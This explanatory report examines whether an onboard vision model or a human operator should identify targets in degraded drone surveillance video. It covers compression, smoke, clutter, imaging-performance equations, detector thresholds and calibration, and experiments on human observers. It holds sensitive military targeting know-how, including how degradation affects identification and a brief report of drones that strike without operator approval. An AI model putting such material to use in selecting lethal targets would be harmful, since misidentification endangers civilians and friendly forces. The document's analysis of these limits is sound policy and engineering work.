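# Should Onboard Computer Vision or a Human Operator Identify Targets in Degraded Surveillance Video?

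## What is being decided, and how the video gets worse

Armed forces use drones to watch ground that soldiers cannot safely reach. The drone's camera produces intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) video. The drone sends this video by radio to an operator, who controls or supervises the drone and judges what the video shows. Some drones now also carry an "edge-deployed" computer-vision model, which runs on the drone's own processor and needs no radio link.

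Jamming, a narrow radio link, smoke or clutter (background objects that hide a target or look like one) can all degrade the video. The operator may then see a much worse picture than the onboard model receives, and how much worse depends on where the damage happens. Militaries are testing whether the model should decide what is a target instead of the operator.

### From the lens to the operator's screen

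The Range Commanders Council's *Digital Motion Imagery Compression Best Practices Guide* (2012), written for US military test ranges, lists the stages an image passes through: the light source, the scene, the air, the lens and sensor, processing, and compression. In dim conditions a camera needs a longer exposure, so moving things smear, and random noise from the sensor makes up more of the signal. Pockets of air at different temperatures bend the light and blur the picture, over ten times more strongly in visible light than in the mid-wave infrared that many thermal cameras record. Smoke and fog reduce contrast by an amount that can be estimated from imaging theory, and a vehicle under trees may show only a few edges. All of this damage is in the image before it leaves the sensor, so it affects both the onboard model and the operator, and a better radio will not remove it.

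The onboard model reads frames straight from the camera, while the operator sees a copy that a video encoder has compressed to fit the radio link. Colour video of 1280 by 720 pixels at 15 frames a second takes about 330 million bits per second uncompressed. In *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) encoded drone video in that format at 0.8 million bits per second, a reduction of roughly four hundred to one. They then cropped the same vehicles from the original frame and the decoded video. The original crops kept fine edges and surface texture, while the video crops had blocky patches and smearing that obscured the details a viewer needs to tell one vehicle from another. This was a pilot on a single sequence, but the cause is general. The common encoders describe each small block of the picture as a mix of coarse and fine patterns,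 and they discard the fine ones first when bits run short.

A drone with a limited channel can compress its video more heavily, send fewer frames or lower the resolution (McGuinness, Balster and Priddy, 2015, *Beyond H.264*). Halving the resolution in both directions removes three quarters of the pixels, and a lower frame rate discards information about motion. Infrared cameras often record 14 bits of brightness per pixel. Cutting that to 8 reduces the number of brightness levels from 16,384 to 256, which may erase detail in a scene with both very hot and very cold parts.

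Clutter already makes targets harder for the operator to see in the scene, and both clutter and noise also reduce video quality during compression. According to the Range Commanders Council, grass, bushes, waves and sensor noise all need more bits than plain sky for the same quality. On a link with a fixed bitrate (the number of bits per second it carries), the encoder therefore uses bits on leaves that it could have used on the truck among them.

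The bitrate can also fall far below 0.8 million bits per second. Xu (2026), in *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, gives a range of a few kilobits to about a megabit per second for tactical radios, satellite links and contested spectrum. Xu could still deliver a small, coarse picture about half a second old over an emulated link of 10 kilobits per second, but at 1 kilobit per second the newest frame was typically 5.9 seconds old.

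Delay also builds up on better links. Uncrewed Systems Technology, a trade magazine, puts frame capture at about 15 milliseconds and encoding at 5 to 10, and the network and decoder add more. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington research institute, reports delays of two to three seconds for pilots of small attack drones. A truck at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

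Radio interruptions leave parts of the picture missing. *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026) describes a drone camera that records many narrow colour bands and flags unusual objects. With its transmission scheme, a 0.2-second radio gap blacks out a large region of the operator's display. Spreading each part of the image over a longer stretch of transmission would make such gaps repairable but add delay. Jamming, the broadcasting of strong radio energy on the frequencies the drone uses, can cut off both picture and control completely, as can a hill between the drone and the operator.

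Compression, frames lost on the link, delay and jamming thus affect only the operator. The onboard model, however, is limited by its computing power. Xu ran a detection program on a small processor board, from a family that some reconnaissance drones carry, and it processed 4.5 frames per second. To keep up with a camera recording 30 frames per second, it had to skip six of every seven frames. In a simulation of that rate, the share of events (mostly people converging on one spot) that it caught fell from 69% to 28%.

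### From a warm shape to a lawful target

The image quality needed depends on what the viewer must establish. Suppose a thermal camera shows a warm shape beside a road. *Detection* is noticing that something is there. *Recognition* is determining its class, in this case a truck. *Identification* is establishing that it is a military truck, of a particular type or belonging to a particular party. *Target confirmation* is the final judgement that this truck is the intended target and that attacking it is lawful.

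Each step up to identification mostly requires finer detail than the one before. Target confirmation also depends on facts the video may not show, such as whether the truck is carrying wounded people or who is in the house behind it.

Identification can fail even with a clear view. Melfi and David's *Is That T-72 Friendly?* describes Allied Spirit 25-01, an exercise in Germany in which American forces worked alongside a Czech unit equipped with T-72 tanks, a Soviet design that the opposing side also had. American observers and helicopter crews repeatedly targeted the Czech tanks. In another exercise, a single brigade made more than 40 misidentifications. Melfi and David, who train US Army units, attribute these errors to soldiers assuming that any Soviet-pattern vehicle is hostile. They recommend teaching drone operators the visual differences between vehicles and giving them a second observer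 and a colleague who can supply the tactical context. The AI tools that units tried in recent exercises at the same centre could tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, but not a tank from an infantry fighting vehicle or one nation's vehicles from another's.

It therefore matters which level a claim about machine vision refers to. A model that reliably finds trucks has done recognition, but the operator, even with a worse picture, may still know the deciding fact, such as that a friendly convoy is due on that road.

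### Four ways to divide the work

People and software can share the task in four arrangements:

1. The operator identifies the target and steers the drone to it.
2. The operator chooses the target and the machine keeps lock-on, meaning that software follows the object the person has picked.
3. The machine proposes a target and the operator confirms or rejects it.
4. The machine selects and attacks a target with no human decision after launch. This is fully autonomous engagement.

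Steering by hand needs a working link until the end of the flight, but lock-on removes that need for the last stretch. In one widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, the pilot finds the target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock, after which the drone continues without further input. Lock-on can go wrong. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) mentions footage of a Russian drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then veered into a pile of debris. In that case, the operator had identified the target and the drone failed to follow it.

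The word "autonomous" obscures this difference. CSIS notes that Ukrainian sources often use it for anything unmanned, and CSIS itself describes a "fully autonomous strike" in which a pilot had picked the target seconds earlier.

The dispute concerns the last two arrangements, because they are the only ones in which software identifies the targets. Where the machine proposes and the operator confirms, a poor link makes it hard to give the operator something to check the proposal against. Xu's system can send the ground a written record of an event in 25 bytes on average, which fits through almost any link, but about one in five reported events was wrong, and the reader cannot tell which from the record alone. Trukhina and Vashkelis tested sending sharp still crops from the original frames alongside the poor video. In one setting the stills took only about 3% of the total bitrate. An operator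 would then see real detail, but only of the objects the software had selected.

When the machine selects and attacks targets alone, no human checks its choice. The US Department of Defense, as quoted by CSIS, calls a weapon autonomous if it can pick targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. CSIS found that humans still made the engagement decisions in Ukraine, but in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed a report of a Russian drone that doesn't need an operator's approval for the final strike.

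### Boxes, scores and thresholds

An onboard model is usually a neural network trained on images in which people had marked and named the objects. For each frame, it computes candidate boxes, each with a number for every class on the model's list. The class with the highest number becomes the box's label, and that number usually serves as the confidence score. Many models then delete duplicate boxes around the same object, and a tracker links boxes across frames so that a truck is treated as the same object throughout. A conventional detector that has "truck" on its list but not "military truck" can recognize a truck but cannot identify it as military, however good the image is.

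A detector keeps only the boxes that score at or above a set threshold, which is 0.3 in Xu's detector. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more real objects. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) reports results for two different general-purpose models, neither trained on aerial imagery, on aerial images containing 86,558 objects. One model raised only 160 false alarms but found 2.3% of the objects. The other found 24.7% but produced 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. These results illustrate the trade-off but are little guide to how a purpose-built system would perform.

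In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) adjusted the threshold of a single detector on road scenes, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% in fog. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28 to 36% at night, and lowering the threshold enough to bring misses back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. In bad conditions, there may be no threshold that keeps both misses and false alarms acceptably low.

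The same paper gives a rule for choosing. Let *p* be the probability that a box contains a real object, and λ the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. Keeping the box costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average. Dropping it costs *p* misses, worth λ*p* false alarms. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when λ*p* ≥ 1 − *p*, that is, when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

Someone searching for survivors might accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss and keep every box scored above 0.1, while someone who considers a false alarm nine times worse than a miss needs a threshold of 0.9. The threshold therefore reflects a judgement about which error is worse, which depends on whether an operator reviews the machine's proposals. A false alarm may take only a few seconds of attention if an operator confirms each proposal, but it can mean a strike on the wrong truck if the machine attacks alone.

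Lowering the threshold can also recover only objects that have a box. *ContextShift* (2026) tested detectors on objects placed against changed backgrounds and found that the extra misses came mainly from objects that got no adequate box. The objects that did get one kept nearly the same high scores. In such cases, an operator who expects doubtful targets to show up with low scores would have no adequate box to review.

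The rule for *p* also assumes that the confidence score is a true probability. A model is calibrated if answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, but the way a network computes its scores doesn't guarantee this. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a network that sorted pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals and produced scores too close to 0 and 1. Scores can be corrected by comparing them with known answers, but the correction holds only while conditions stay similar. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved to new surroundings, reports that calibration often fails there, leaving scores too high or too low, and is difficult to repair without labelled examples from the new surroundings. Such examples will rarely exist for this valley in this smoke. Suppose that boxes scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten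 in clear air and six times in ten in smoke. A threshold of 0.9 would accept these boxes in both conditions, and the operator would see the same score.

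## What imaging theory predicts for poor links, smoke and clutter

Imaging theory estimates how likely a person is to detect, recognize or identify an object, given the camera, the distance and the atmospheric conditions. The US Army developed much of it to design and compare sensors. Its equations help separate image degradation that affects both the operator and the onboard model from degradation that affects only the operator. Because the equations describe human viewers, they can describe the image a neural network receives but not how well the network will identify targets in it.

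### Johnson's criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, proposed using stripes to measure a camera's usefulness. If the camera shows a distant truck, a tester would replace the truck with a panel of dark and bright stripes whose contrast matches that between the truck and its background, then make the stripes finer until a viewer can no longer tell them apart. One dark and one bright stripe form a *cycle*. The number of cycles that fit across the truck at that limit measures how much detail the camera shows.

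Johnson then worked out how many cycles a group of observers needs to succeed half the time. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives his results as 1.0 cycle for detection, 1.4 for seeing which way the target faces, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification, with a margin of 20 to 25% on each. A cycle takes at least two pixels, so detection needs about two pixels across the target and identification about thirteen. The number of cycles on the target is inversely proportional to distance. If half the observers can detect a vehicle at 6.4 km, it must therefore be within 1 km for half of them to identify it. Halving the video's resolution halves both distances.

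Johnson meant these figures as a rough guide for his own branch, and he knew they would change with the viewing angle. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a naval study in which the ratio between a single ship's two visible dimensions ranged from 1.2 to 14.6 depending on the angle, and much of the visible area did not help tell one type of ship from another.

A more basic weakness is that the method uses only the finest stripes a viewer can see. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of a hillside town. When they blur it and add noise, the high-contrast details stay visible and the faint ones disappear. Smoke and heavy compression have the same effect, so a viewer who needs the faint shading on a hull to tell two tanks apart can no longer see it, even though the measured limit may have hardly changed.

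### The targeting task performance metric

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, who worked at the Army's night-vision laboratory, therefore proposed a measure that takes in every level of detail. Let ξ be the fineness of a stripe pattern in cycles per milliradian, where one milliradian is the angle that a one-metre object spans at one kilometre. Let CTF(ξ) be the lowest contrast at which a viewer can still see stripes of that fineness through the lens, sensor, display and eye together. Let *C* be the target's contrast with its background by the time the light reaches the camera. Then

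TTP = ∫ √( *C* / CTF(ξ) ) dξ,

where the integral runs over every fineness at which *C* exceeds CTF(ξ). Johnson's method in effect counts each of these as 1. The TTP metric gives more weight to details that stand well clear of the threshold, but the square root makes each further bit of contrast worth less than the one before.

Multiplying by the target's apparent size gives the number of resolved cycles:

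*V* = (*s* / *R*) × TTP,

where *s* is the square root of the target's visible area in metres and *R* is the distance in kilometres. The difficulty of the task enters through *V*50, the number of resolved cycles at which observers succeed half the time. The probability of success is

*P* = (*V*/*V*50)^*E* / [1 + (*V*/*V*50)^*E*], with *E* = 1.51 + 0.24 (*V*/*V*50).

If *V* equals *V*50, *P* is 50%. If *V* is twice *V*50, the exponent is 1.99, two to that power is about 3.97, and *P* is 3.97/4.97, or about 80%. If *V* is half of *V*50, the exponent is 1.63 and *P* is about 24%. An operator who is right about 80% of the time would therefore be right about half the time after losing half the resolved cycles, and there is no sharp point at which the video becomes useless.

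*V*50 values come from experiments with trained observers, or from comparison with similar experiments. They are higher than Johnson's values because the metric counts surplus contrast. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* (Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen, 2004) puts the ratio at about 2.7 to 1 for recognition and identification. The table below applies the *V*50 values that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give for military vehicles to a camera that lets half the observers detect a vehicle at 10 km in perfectly clear air with little clutter.

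| Task | *V*50 | Distance for 50% success | Success at 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a vehicle, low clutter | 2 | 10 km | 94% |
| Detect a vehicle, medium clutter | 4.6 | 4.3 km | 67% |
| Recognize as tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier | 14.5 | 1.4 km | 22% |
| Identify among 9 tracked vehicles | 20.0 | 1.0 km | 15% |
| Identify among 12 tracked vehicles | 23.3 | 0.9 km | 12% |

At 3 km, nearly every observer would notice the vehicle, but only about one in eight could identify it. Any further loss of image quality would affect observers who are already mostly guessing about identity. The model's percentages exclude lucky guesses, although an observer choosing at random among twelve vehicles would be right 8% of the time. They also exclude lapses. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that groups of trained, conscientious observers levelled off at about 90% correct even on good images,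 and they could not trace the remaining errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation.

Identification became easier in their data when they dropped three of the twelve vehicles that resembled others in the set. The difficulty of identifying a vehicle therefore depends on which other vehicles might be present. They give the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq used Russian T-72 tanks, while Egypt, on the American side, owned both the similar-looking T-62 and the American M60. An observer could safely call a tank Iraqi from farther away if the Egyptians had brought M60s than if they had brought T-62s. In the exercise in Germany where both sides drove T-72s, no number of cycles across the hull would have been enough to tell friend from foe without some marking to look for.

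The model also works outside the laboratory, within limits. To get a human baseline for AI detectors, Zhang, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization*, asked 11 people to click on every radio tower they could find in 150 images from roads around Orlando, Florida. Some images came from a near-infrared camera, which records reflected light just beyond red, and the others from a long-wave infrared camera, which records heat. The team shrank the near-infrared images to roughly match the thermal camera's 640 by 512 pixels. Fitting the curve gave a *V*50 of 5.5 and a 50% range of 3.38 km in near infrared, against 6.7 and 1.37 km in long-wave infrared. Observers therefore needed nearly the same number of resolved cycles with either camera, but the thermal camera resolved far fewer at a distance, mainly because of the air.

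### Smoke, and when a thermal camera helps

Haze dims the light from an object and adds light of its own. Yara (2026), in *HorusEye*, uses the standard equation for this to put artificial fog into photographs:

*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*·(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−β*d*).

Here *J* is the brightness a point would have in clear air, *I* is the brightness the camera records, and *A* is the brightness of the haze. The distance through the haze is *d*, and β measures how strongly each metre of haze scatters light. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera directly.

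Haze adds the same brightness, *A*(1 − *t*), to a truck and to the road beside it. This term cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference in brightness is multiplied by *t*. If the haze is about as bright as the scene, contrast falls by the same factor, to 37% of its clear-air value at β*d* = 1 and to 5% at β*d* = 3. In smoke that fills the whole valley, doubling the distance squares the transmission, so 37% becomes 14%. Flying closer then makes the target look larger and leaves less smoke in the way. A bank of smoke with a fixed thickness reduces contrast by the same factor from any distance beyond it.

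The TTP metric converts this loss into a probability. In Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's example camera, a viewer needs a contrast of only 0.0037 to see stripes of 2 cycles per milliradian, but 0.23 to see stripes of 7. For a target with a contrast of 0.23 in clear air, smoke at β*d* = 1 reduces the finest visible stripes from 7 to about 6.1 cycles per milliradian, a loss of about 12% by Johnson's method. The TTP falls by about 41%, because all the coarser details lose contrast too. If observers identify the target 80% of the time in clear air, the probability at the same distance drops to about 57% in this smoke and about 15% at β*d* = 3.

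That calculation assumes nobody adjusts the picture. Turning up the gain can make a faint vehicle visible again, but it also amplifies the sensor's noise, and beyond some point the noise hides the vehicle.

The onboard model loses the same contrast, but it may keep a small advantage in precision. Suppose the truck differs from the road by 40 of the 256 brightness levels in ordinary 8-bit video. At β*d* = 3 the difference is 2 levels, which a low-bitrate encoder may well round away. A 14-bit sensor divides the same brightness range into 64 times as many steps, so the model would have a difference of 128 steps, which is usable if the noise is lower than that. Stretching the contrast on the drone before compression would give the operator much of the same benefit, so the extra precision is a weak argument for removing the operator.

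Real smoke also drifts and thins. Sjaardema and colleagues describe simulations by Rotman, Gordon and Kowalczyk in which observers generally had a better chance of detecting a tank in smoke of changing density than in constant smoke. A viewer can use the moments when the smoke thins. If the link delivers a frame every few seconds, the operator may never see those moments, and an onboard model that skips most frames may miss them too.

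Whether a thermal camera helps depends mainly on the size of the particles. Particles scatter light strongly unless they are much smaller than its wavelength. Smoke from burning wood or fuel consists mostly of particles under a micrometre across. These are large enough to scatter visible light, which has wavelengths of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, but long-wave thermal cameras record wavelengths of roughly 8 to 12 micrometres, and most of that radiation passes through. If β were ten times smaller in the thermal band, smoke that left 5% of the visible contrast would leave 74% of the thermal contrast.

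Several things can take this advantage away:

- Fog droplets and dust grains are often as large as thermal wavelengths, so they scatter heat radiation too. Fog still tends to hide objects from visible cameras more than from infrared ones.
- Some military smokes contain particles that block infrared as well as visible light.
- Hot smoke and flames give off heat radiation of their own, which can swamp the target's.
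- A vehicle that has cooled to the temperature of the ground has almost no thermal contrast to begin with, even in clean air.
- Water vapour absorbs long-wave infrared. In the humid Florida air, Zhang and colleagues fitted a transmission of 0.23 per kilometre for the thermal camera and 0.75 for the near-infrared one. At 1.37 km, the thermal camera had only about 13% of the original contrast left.

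A thermal image also lacks paint, lettering and shadow, so a thermal camera may well find a truck in smoke without showing whose it is. In one set of tests on tanks in Sjaardema and colleagues' history, observers needed 7.5 cycles with a visible camera and 11.5 with an infrared one, so the infrared camera had to be about a third closer. In tests on small boats, observers needed 4.0 cycles in visible light but only 2.8 in mid-wave infrared, so infrared does not always require more cycles.

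There is less evidence on smoke than the exponential equation suggests. Sjaardema and colleagues point out that experimenters often reported "heavy fog" without measuring the number or size of the droplets, and that few field tests exist because fog keeps changing. A fog model from 1975 was accurate to within 20% under the best conditions. The equation is a reasonable guide to how fast contrast disappears, but it requires a value of β for the smoke in question, which nobody has over a battlefield.

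### What a narrow link removes

Full high-definition video has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels per frame. Encoders usually start from 12 bits per pixel, because they keep colour at lower resolution than brightness. At 30 frames a second this makes

1,920 × 1,080 × 30 × 12 ≈ 746 million bits per second.

A link carrying 2 million bits per second therefore requires compression of roughly 370 to 1, which leaves about 0.03 bits per pixel. If the bits were shared equally, a truck covering 30 by 15 pixels would get about 14 bits per frame, less than it takes to write two letters of text. In practice the encoder does much better when the background is still, because it sends the background once and then only the changes. Most of that saving disappears when the background is moving leaves.

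The drone can reduce the amount of data before encoding by lowering the resolution or the frame rate. At 640 by 360 pixels, the same video comes to 83 million bits per second and needs only 41-fold compression, but each object has a third as many pixels across it and so at most a third of the cycles. Sending 5 frames a second at full resolution needs 62-fold compression and keeps the detail of each frame but shows less of the motion. The slower video is probably better for identifying a parked vehicle but may not be for following a moving one.

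Tasks that need finer detail should fail first as compression increases. *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, an early US Army study of mini-drone video, found that recognition suffered at a compression ratio of 7.5 to 1, and detection only at 15 to 1. Those ratios don't apply to modern encoders, which discard information far more selectively.

Theorists usually represent compression as additional blur, which lets them include it in CTF(ξ) with the lens and the display. This approximation is doubtful because lens blur affects every scene equally, whereas an encoder may preserve a truck on bare sand but smear the same truck in a hedge. *On use of image quality metrics for perceptual blur modeling* (2018) examines when an average blur can represent compression.

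Image analysts instead grade a picture by what they can do with it. The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) runs from 0 to 9, and each level has a list of tasks. According to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997), the scale arose because simple physical measures such as resolution did not adequately predict how useful an image would be. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page, *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, pairs the levels with the size of the smallest detail resolved on the ground. At level 4 (1.2 to 2.5 metres), an analyst can identify tracked and wheeled vehicles by general type when they stand in groups. At level 6 (0.40 to 0.75 metres), the analyst can make out the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck, and at level 9 (under 0.10 metres), the truck's registration number.

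An equation links the scale to the camera. In the version that Blasch, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of compression-induced image interpretability degradation*, use,

NIIRS = 11.81 + 3.32 log₁₀(RER / GSD) − 1.48 *H* − *G*/SNR.

GSD is the distance on the ground between neighbouring pixels, in inches, and RER measures how crisply the image renders an edge. The remaining terms lower the rating for halos left by sharpening (*H*) and for noise. Since 3.32 × log₁₀ 2 is almost exactly 1, doubling the ground distance between pixels lowers the rating by one level, as does halving the crispness of edges. Cutting the video's width from 1,920 to 640 pixels triples the ground distance and lowers the rating by about 1.6 levels, which is most of the difference between an image that shows spare tyres and one that shows only groups of vehicles.

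Compression changes the edges but not the ground distance, so Blasch and colleagues predicted the loss from the edges alone. They compared their predictions with four experts' ratings of compressed versions of 30 frames from an Air Force video collection. For H.264, a very common video encoder, the predictions explained 94% of the variation in the ratings. A drone could in principle run such a check on its own video and warn the operator when the picture is no longer good enough for identifying targets. However, the test used still frames, and the team does not regard the method as fully validated.

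A video version of the scale adds a moving element to each task, such as following a vehicle through traffic, so the frame rate matters as well as the detail. *Loss of interpretability due to compression effects* (Young, Bakir and colleagues, 2010) found that ratings on this scale fell as compression increased.

The onboard model avoids these losses only because it runs on the drone. *Estimating performance limits for automatic target recognition in compressed video* explains that when processors were too weak to recognize targets at the sensor, engineers studied recognition software that worked on compressed video at a remote site. That software received the same damaged video as a human viewer.

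Running the detector on the drone can lose detail too, because many detectors accept only a fixed, fairly small image, which also suits a small processor. If software shrinks the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, a target shrinks from 30 pixels wide to 10 and keeps one ninth of its area. The most cycles it can hold drops from 15, well above Johnson's 6.4 for identification, to 5, which is enough for recognition but not for identification. Careless shrinking also produces false patterns. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs mention fence posts that grow fatter, grow thinner or vanish when an image has too few samples.

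Johnson's thresholds were measured on human observers, so a network may need more or fewer pixels than a person does. But no network can use detail that was lost when the frame was shrunk. The drone can instead process the frame in full-resolution pieces, but this takes several times as much computing and so lowers the frame rate. It is not obvious whether a model working on a shrunken frame has a better picture than an operator viewing a moderately compressed full-size one.

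### A still picture instead of video

If the link can't carry full video, the drone can send one good still image instead. When the onboard model proposes a target, it crops that part of the original frame and transmits only the crop. A 10-kilobyte crop is 80,000 bits, which a link of 100 kilobits per second carries in 0.8 seconds. Live high-definition video would need compression of about 7,500 to 1 to fit the same link.

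A crop of 200 by 200 pixels would get 2 bits per pixel, about 60 times as much as the video on the 2-megabit link. A truck 30 pixels wide would arrive with nearly all its original detail and much of its surroundings. So a person can sometimes confirm a target over a link that could never carry usable video. The small pilot in which Trukhina and Vashkelis sent sharp crops alongside poor video supports this idea.

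Delay is one limit. A truck at 60 km/h moves 13 metres in 0.8 seconds. At 10 kilobits per second the crop takes 8 seconds to send, in which the truck covers 133 metres, and at 1 kilobit per second it takes 80 seconds. Lost packets, other traffic on the link and the operator's thinking time add to the delay. This matters little for a parked vehicle, but if the vehicle is moving, the drone has to keep track of the right one until the answer comes back. If jamming cuts the link completely, the operator receives no crop.

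Cropping tightly to a target can remove context needed to interpret it. Yara asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether a person was standing, sitting or lying. Cropping colour images to the person raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 94% to 98%. With colour photographs turned grey, which Yara calls thermal images, cropping lowered it from 94% to 68%. Yara attributes the drop to losing the chair, bed or ground that showed the person's posture. Another model, BLIP-2, improved with cropping in both cases. Yara did not test human viewers or real thermal images, but the explanation would apply to people too. Someone who sees only a truck cannot see the ambulance ahead of it or the checkpoint where it has stopped. A wide margin around the target would guard against this and take few bits, and a small, coarse picture of the whole scene would help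 further.

The operator sees only what the model sends, so they can reject a false alarm but cannot notice a target the model missed or a group of children just outside the crop. A single still also shows no movement, though two or three taken a few seconds apart would show some and fit within the link's capacity.

### What the equations leave out

Clutter is the largest gap in the theory. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show two thermal images of one vehicle in the same place, with the same contrast against its immediate background. The vehicle stands out at once in the first image but is hard to find in the second, where surrounding objects have grown hot. They estimate that clutter can change the range at which observers find a target by a factor of four, more than almost any feature of the sensor. The history by Sjaardema and colleagues also describes an experiment in which detection required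 0.5 cycles in low clutter and 2.5 in high clutter.

Modellers have tried to add clutter to the formulas. A US Army model from 2005 sets the required cycles at 0.75 *C* [(*C*/Δ*T*)² + 1], where Δ*T* is the thermal contrast in degrees and *C* (here a clutter score, not contrast) is 1 for low clutter and 2.7 for high. For a thermal contrast of 3 degrees, this gives 0.8 cycles in low clutter and 3.7 in high. There is no agreed way to measure clutter, so the score is the model's weak point. Intuition is also a poor guide. In a 1970 experiment, observers found vehicles more often among foliage than on plain sand.

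At high values of *V*, the basic curve predicts that people will find nearly every tower, but observers in Zhang and colleagues' tower experiment consistently found fewer, mostly in the near-infrared images. Those images were sharp enough to make towers easier to see, but they also clearly showed telephone poles and streetlights, which look like towers. The experiment counted only misses, not false alarms, so it probably understates the problem.

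The figures for detection are low partly because they allow for false alarms. In Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's search experiments, an observer with a good imager and many targets around typically zoomed in three times before finding one, and more often with a poorer imager or fewer targets. One or two cycles are enough for detection because someone then takes a closer look. An armed drone that acted on detection alone would act before that closer look, when most candidates turn out not to be targets.

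The curve also describes the performance of groups of observers, which is how Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001) present the Army's model in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*. Individual scores vary more than chance alone would produce, so when the model predicts 50%, one operator may score 30% and another 70%. The theory offers no equivalent of *V*50 for the onboard vision model. Early comparisons cited by Blasch and colleagues suggest that people and machines respond to different characteristics of an image, so a picture that is poor for one may be adequate for the other.

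These equations also have no term for the status of the people in the picture. Researchers have extended the cycle method to human activities, such as telling someone pointing a rifle from someone using an axe. With enough cycles an observer can identify a rifle, but that does not establish that its owner is a lawful target. In many places civilians carry rifles, and a wounded or surrendering soldier may have one within reach.

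## Experiments on human observers watching poor imagery

Imaging theory predicts how well an average observer should do. Researchers have measured how well people actually do by showing deliberately degraded pictures to soldiers, image analysts, company staff or online volunteers and counting their mistakes.

### Compression and haze

In the late 1970s the US Army was developing a reconnaissance drone that had to keep sending video while an enemy jammed its radio link. Jamming is less effective against a signal that needs less bandwidth, so the Army wanted to know how far it could compress the video before operators stopped seeing targets. *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980) reports an experiment on this question with 12 Hughes Aircraft employees, all of whom had good eyesight and some experience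 of such tests.

The team photographed model tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns, trucks and jeeps, and placed the images in aerial photographs of countryside. In each trial the target began three screen lines high and grew in 15 steps. At each step the observers said whether they saw a target and, once they had found it, what type it was. The table gives the average height a target had to reach.

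| Compression | Screen lines to detect | Screen lines to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| None to 3.75:1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 7.5:1 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 15:1 | 12.5 | 22.3 |

Compression of up to 3.75 to 1 made no appreciable difference. At 15 to 1, targets had to appear about two and a half times as tall, so the drone would have to fly to roughly 40% of the original distance to give the operator the same chance. Modern encoders can compress much further before they do this much damage, but operators' performance probably still holds steady at first and then drops steeply as compression increases.

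These averages combine results for groups and single vehicles, which differed greatly. Half the observers looked for groups of ten parked vehicles and found them at just over three lines, regardless of compression. The other half looked for single vehicles and needed about ten lines. At the heaviest compression, they never found about a quarter of the single vehicles.

Searching caused much of the difficulty. When six more people saw only an 18-metre-wide patch of ground around a single vehicle, they always noticed the vehicle at three lines, and they also needed fewer lines to recognize it. An operator who already knows where to look can therefore tolerate a much worse picture.

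The team also simulated haze by lowering the contrast between target and background from 0.70 to 0.18. According to the TTP equation, observers should then have needed roughly twice as much detail, but the team found no significant effect. This surprised Agin and colleagues, who cite an earlier experiment in which observers detected 35% of vehicles at a contrast of 0.45 and 78% at 0.90. Their own data trended in the expected direction, so the test, in which 12 people viewed 15 scenes each, may have been too small. The test is also weak evidence about smoke, because the simulated haze was uniform.

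### Fewer frames and late frames

A second experiment by the same team tested low frame rates. Fifteen people steered a simulated drone camera over a landscape to find a rectangle that stood out clearly from the ground. They took an average of 57 seconds at 7.5 frames a second, 71 seconds at about two frames a second, 116 seconds at one frame every two seconds, and 155 seconds at one frame every eight seconds. A drone flying at 80 miles an hour would have had about 93 seconds to search the area. Within that time, people found the target in 80% of trials at the highest frame rate and 10% at the lowest.

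The participants then had to centre the camera on a target already in view. With an ordinary control stick this took 79 seconds on average across the four frame rates, because at low rates people overshot while waiting for the next frame and often lost the target. A second display held the picture steady over the ground and marked where the next frame would be centred. This cut the average to 7 seconds, and the task remained easy even at one frame every eight seconds. The improved display made up for the slow link when operators were steering, but it did not speed up the initial search because it could not show them ground that the drone had not yet sent.

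The frame rate needed also depends on how faint the target is. In *Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate on Motion Imagery Interpretability*, Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues had nine viewers search 288 ten-second clips for a small moving shape only 1 to 5% darker than its background. Viewers detected and identified it significantly less often below 10 frames a second. Faster movement made the shape easier to detect at 30 frames a second but harder at one frame a second.

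People can spot a moving object that would be nearly invisible in a still image, but a low frame rate takes this ability away. Frame rate may matter less when the imagery is clearer. In a test with high-definition aerial clips that had no compression damage, reducing the rate from 60 to 7.5 frames a second made no significant difference to how much people could interpret.

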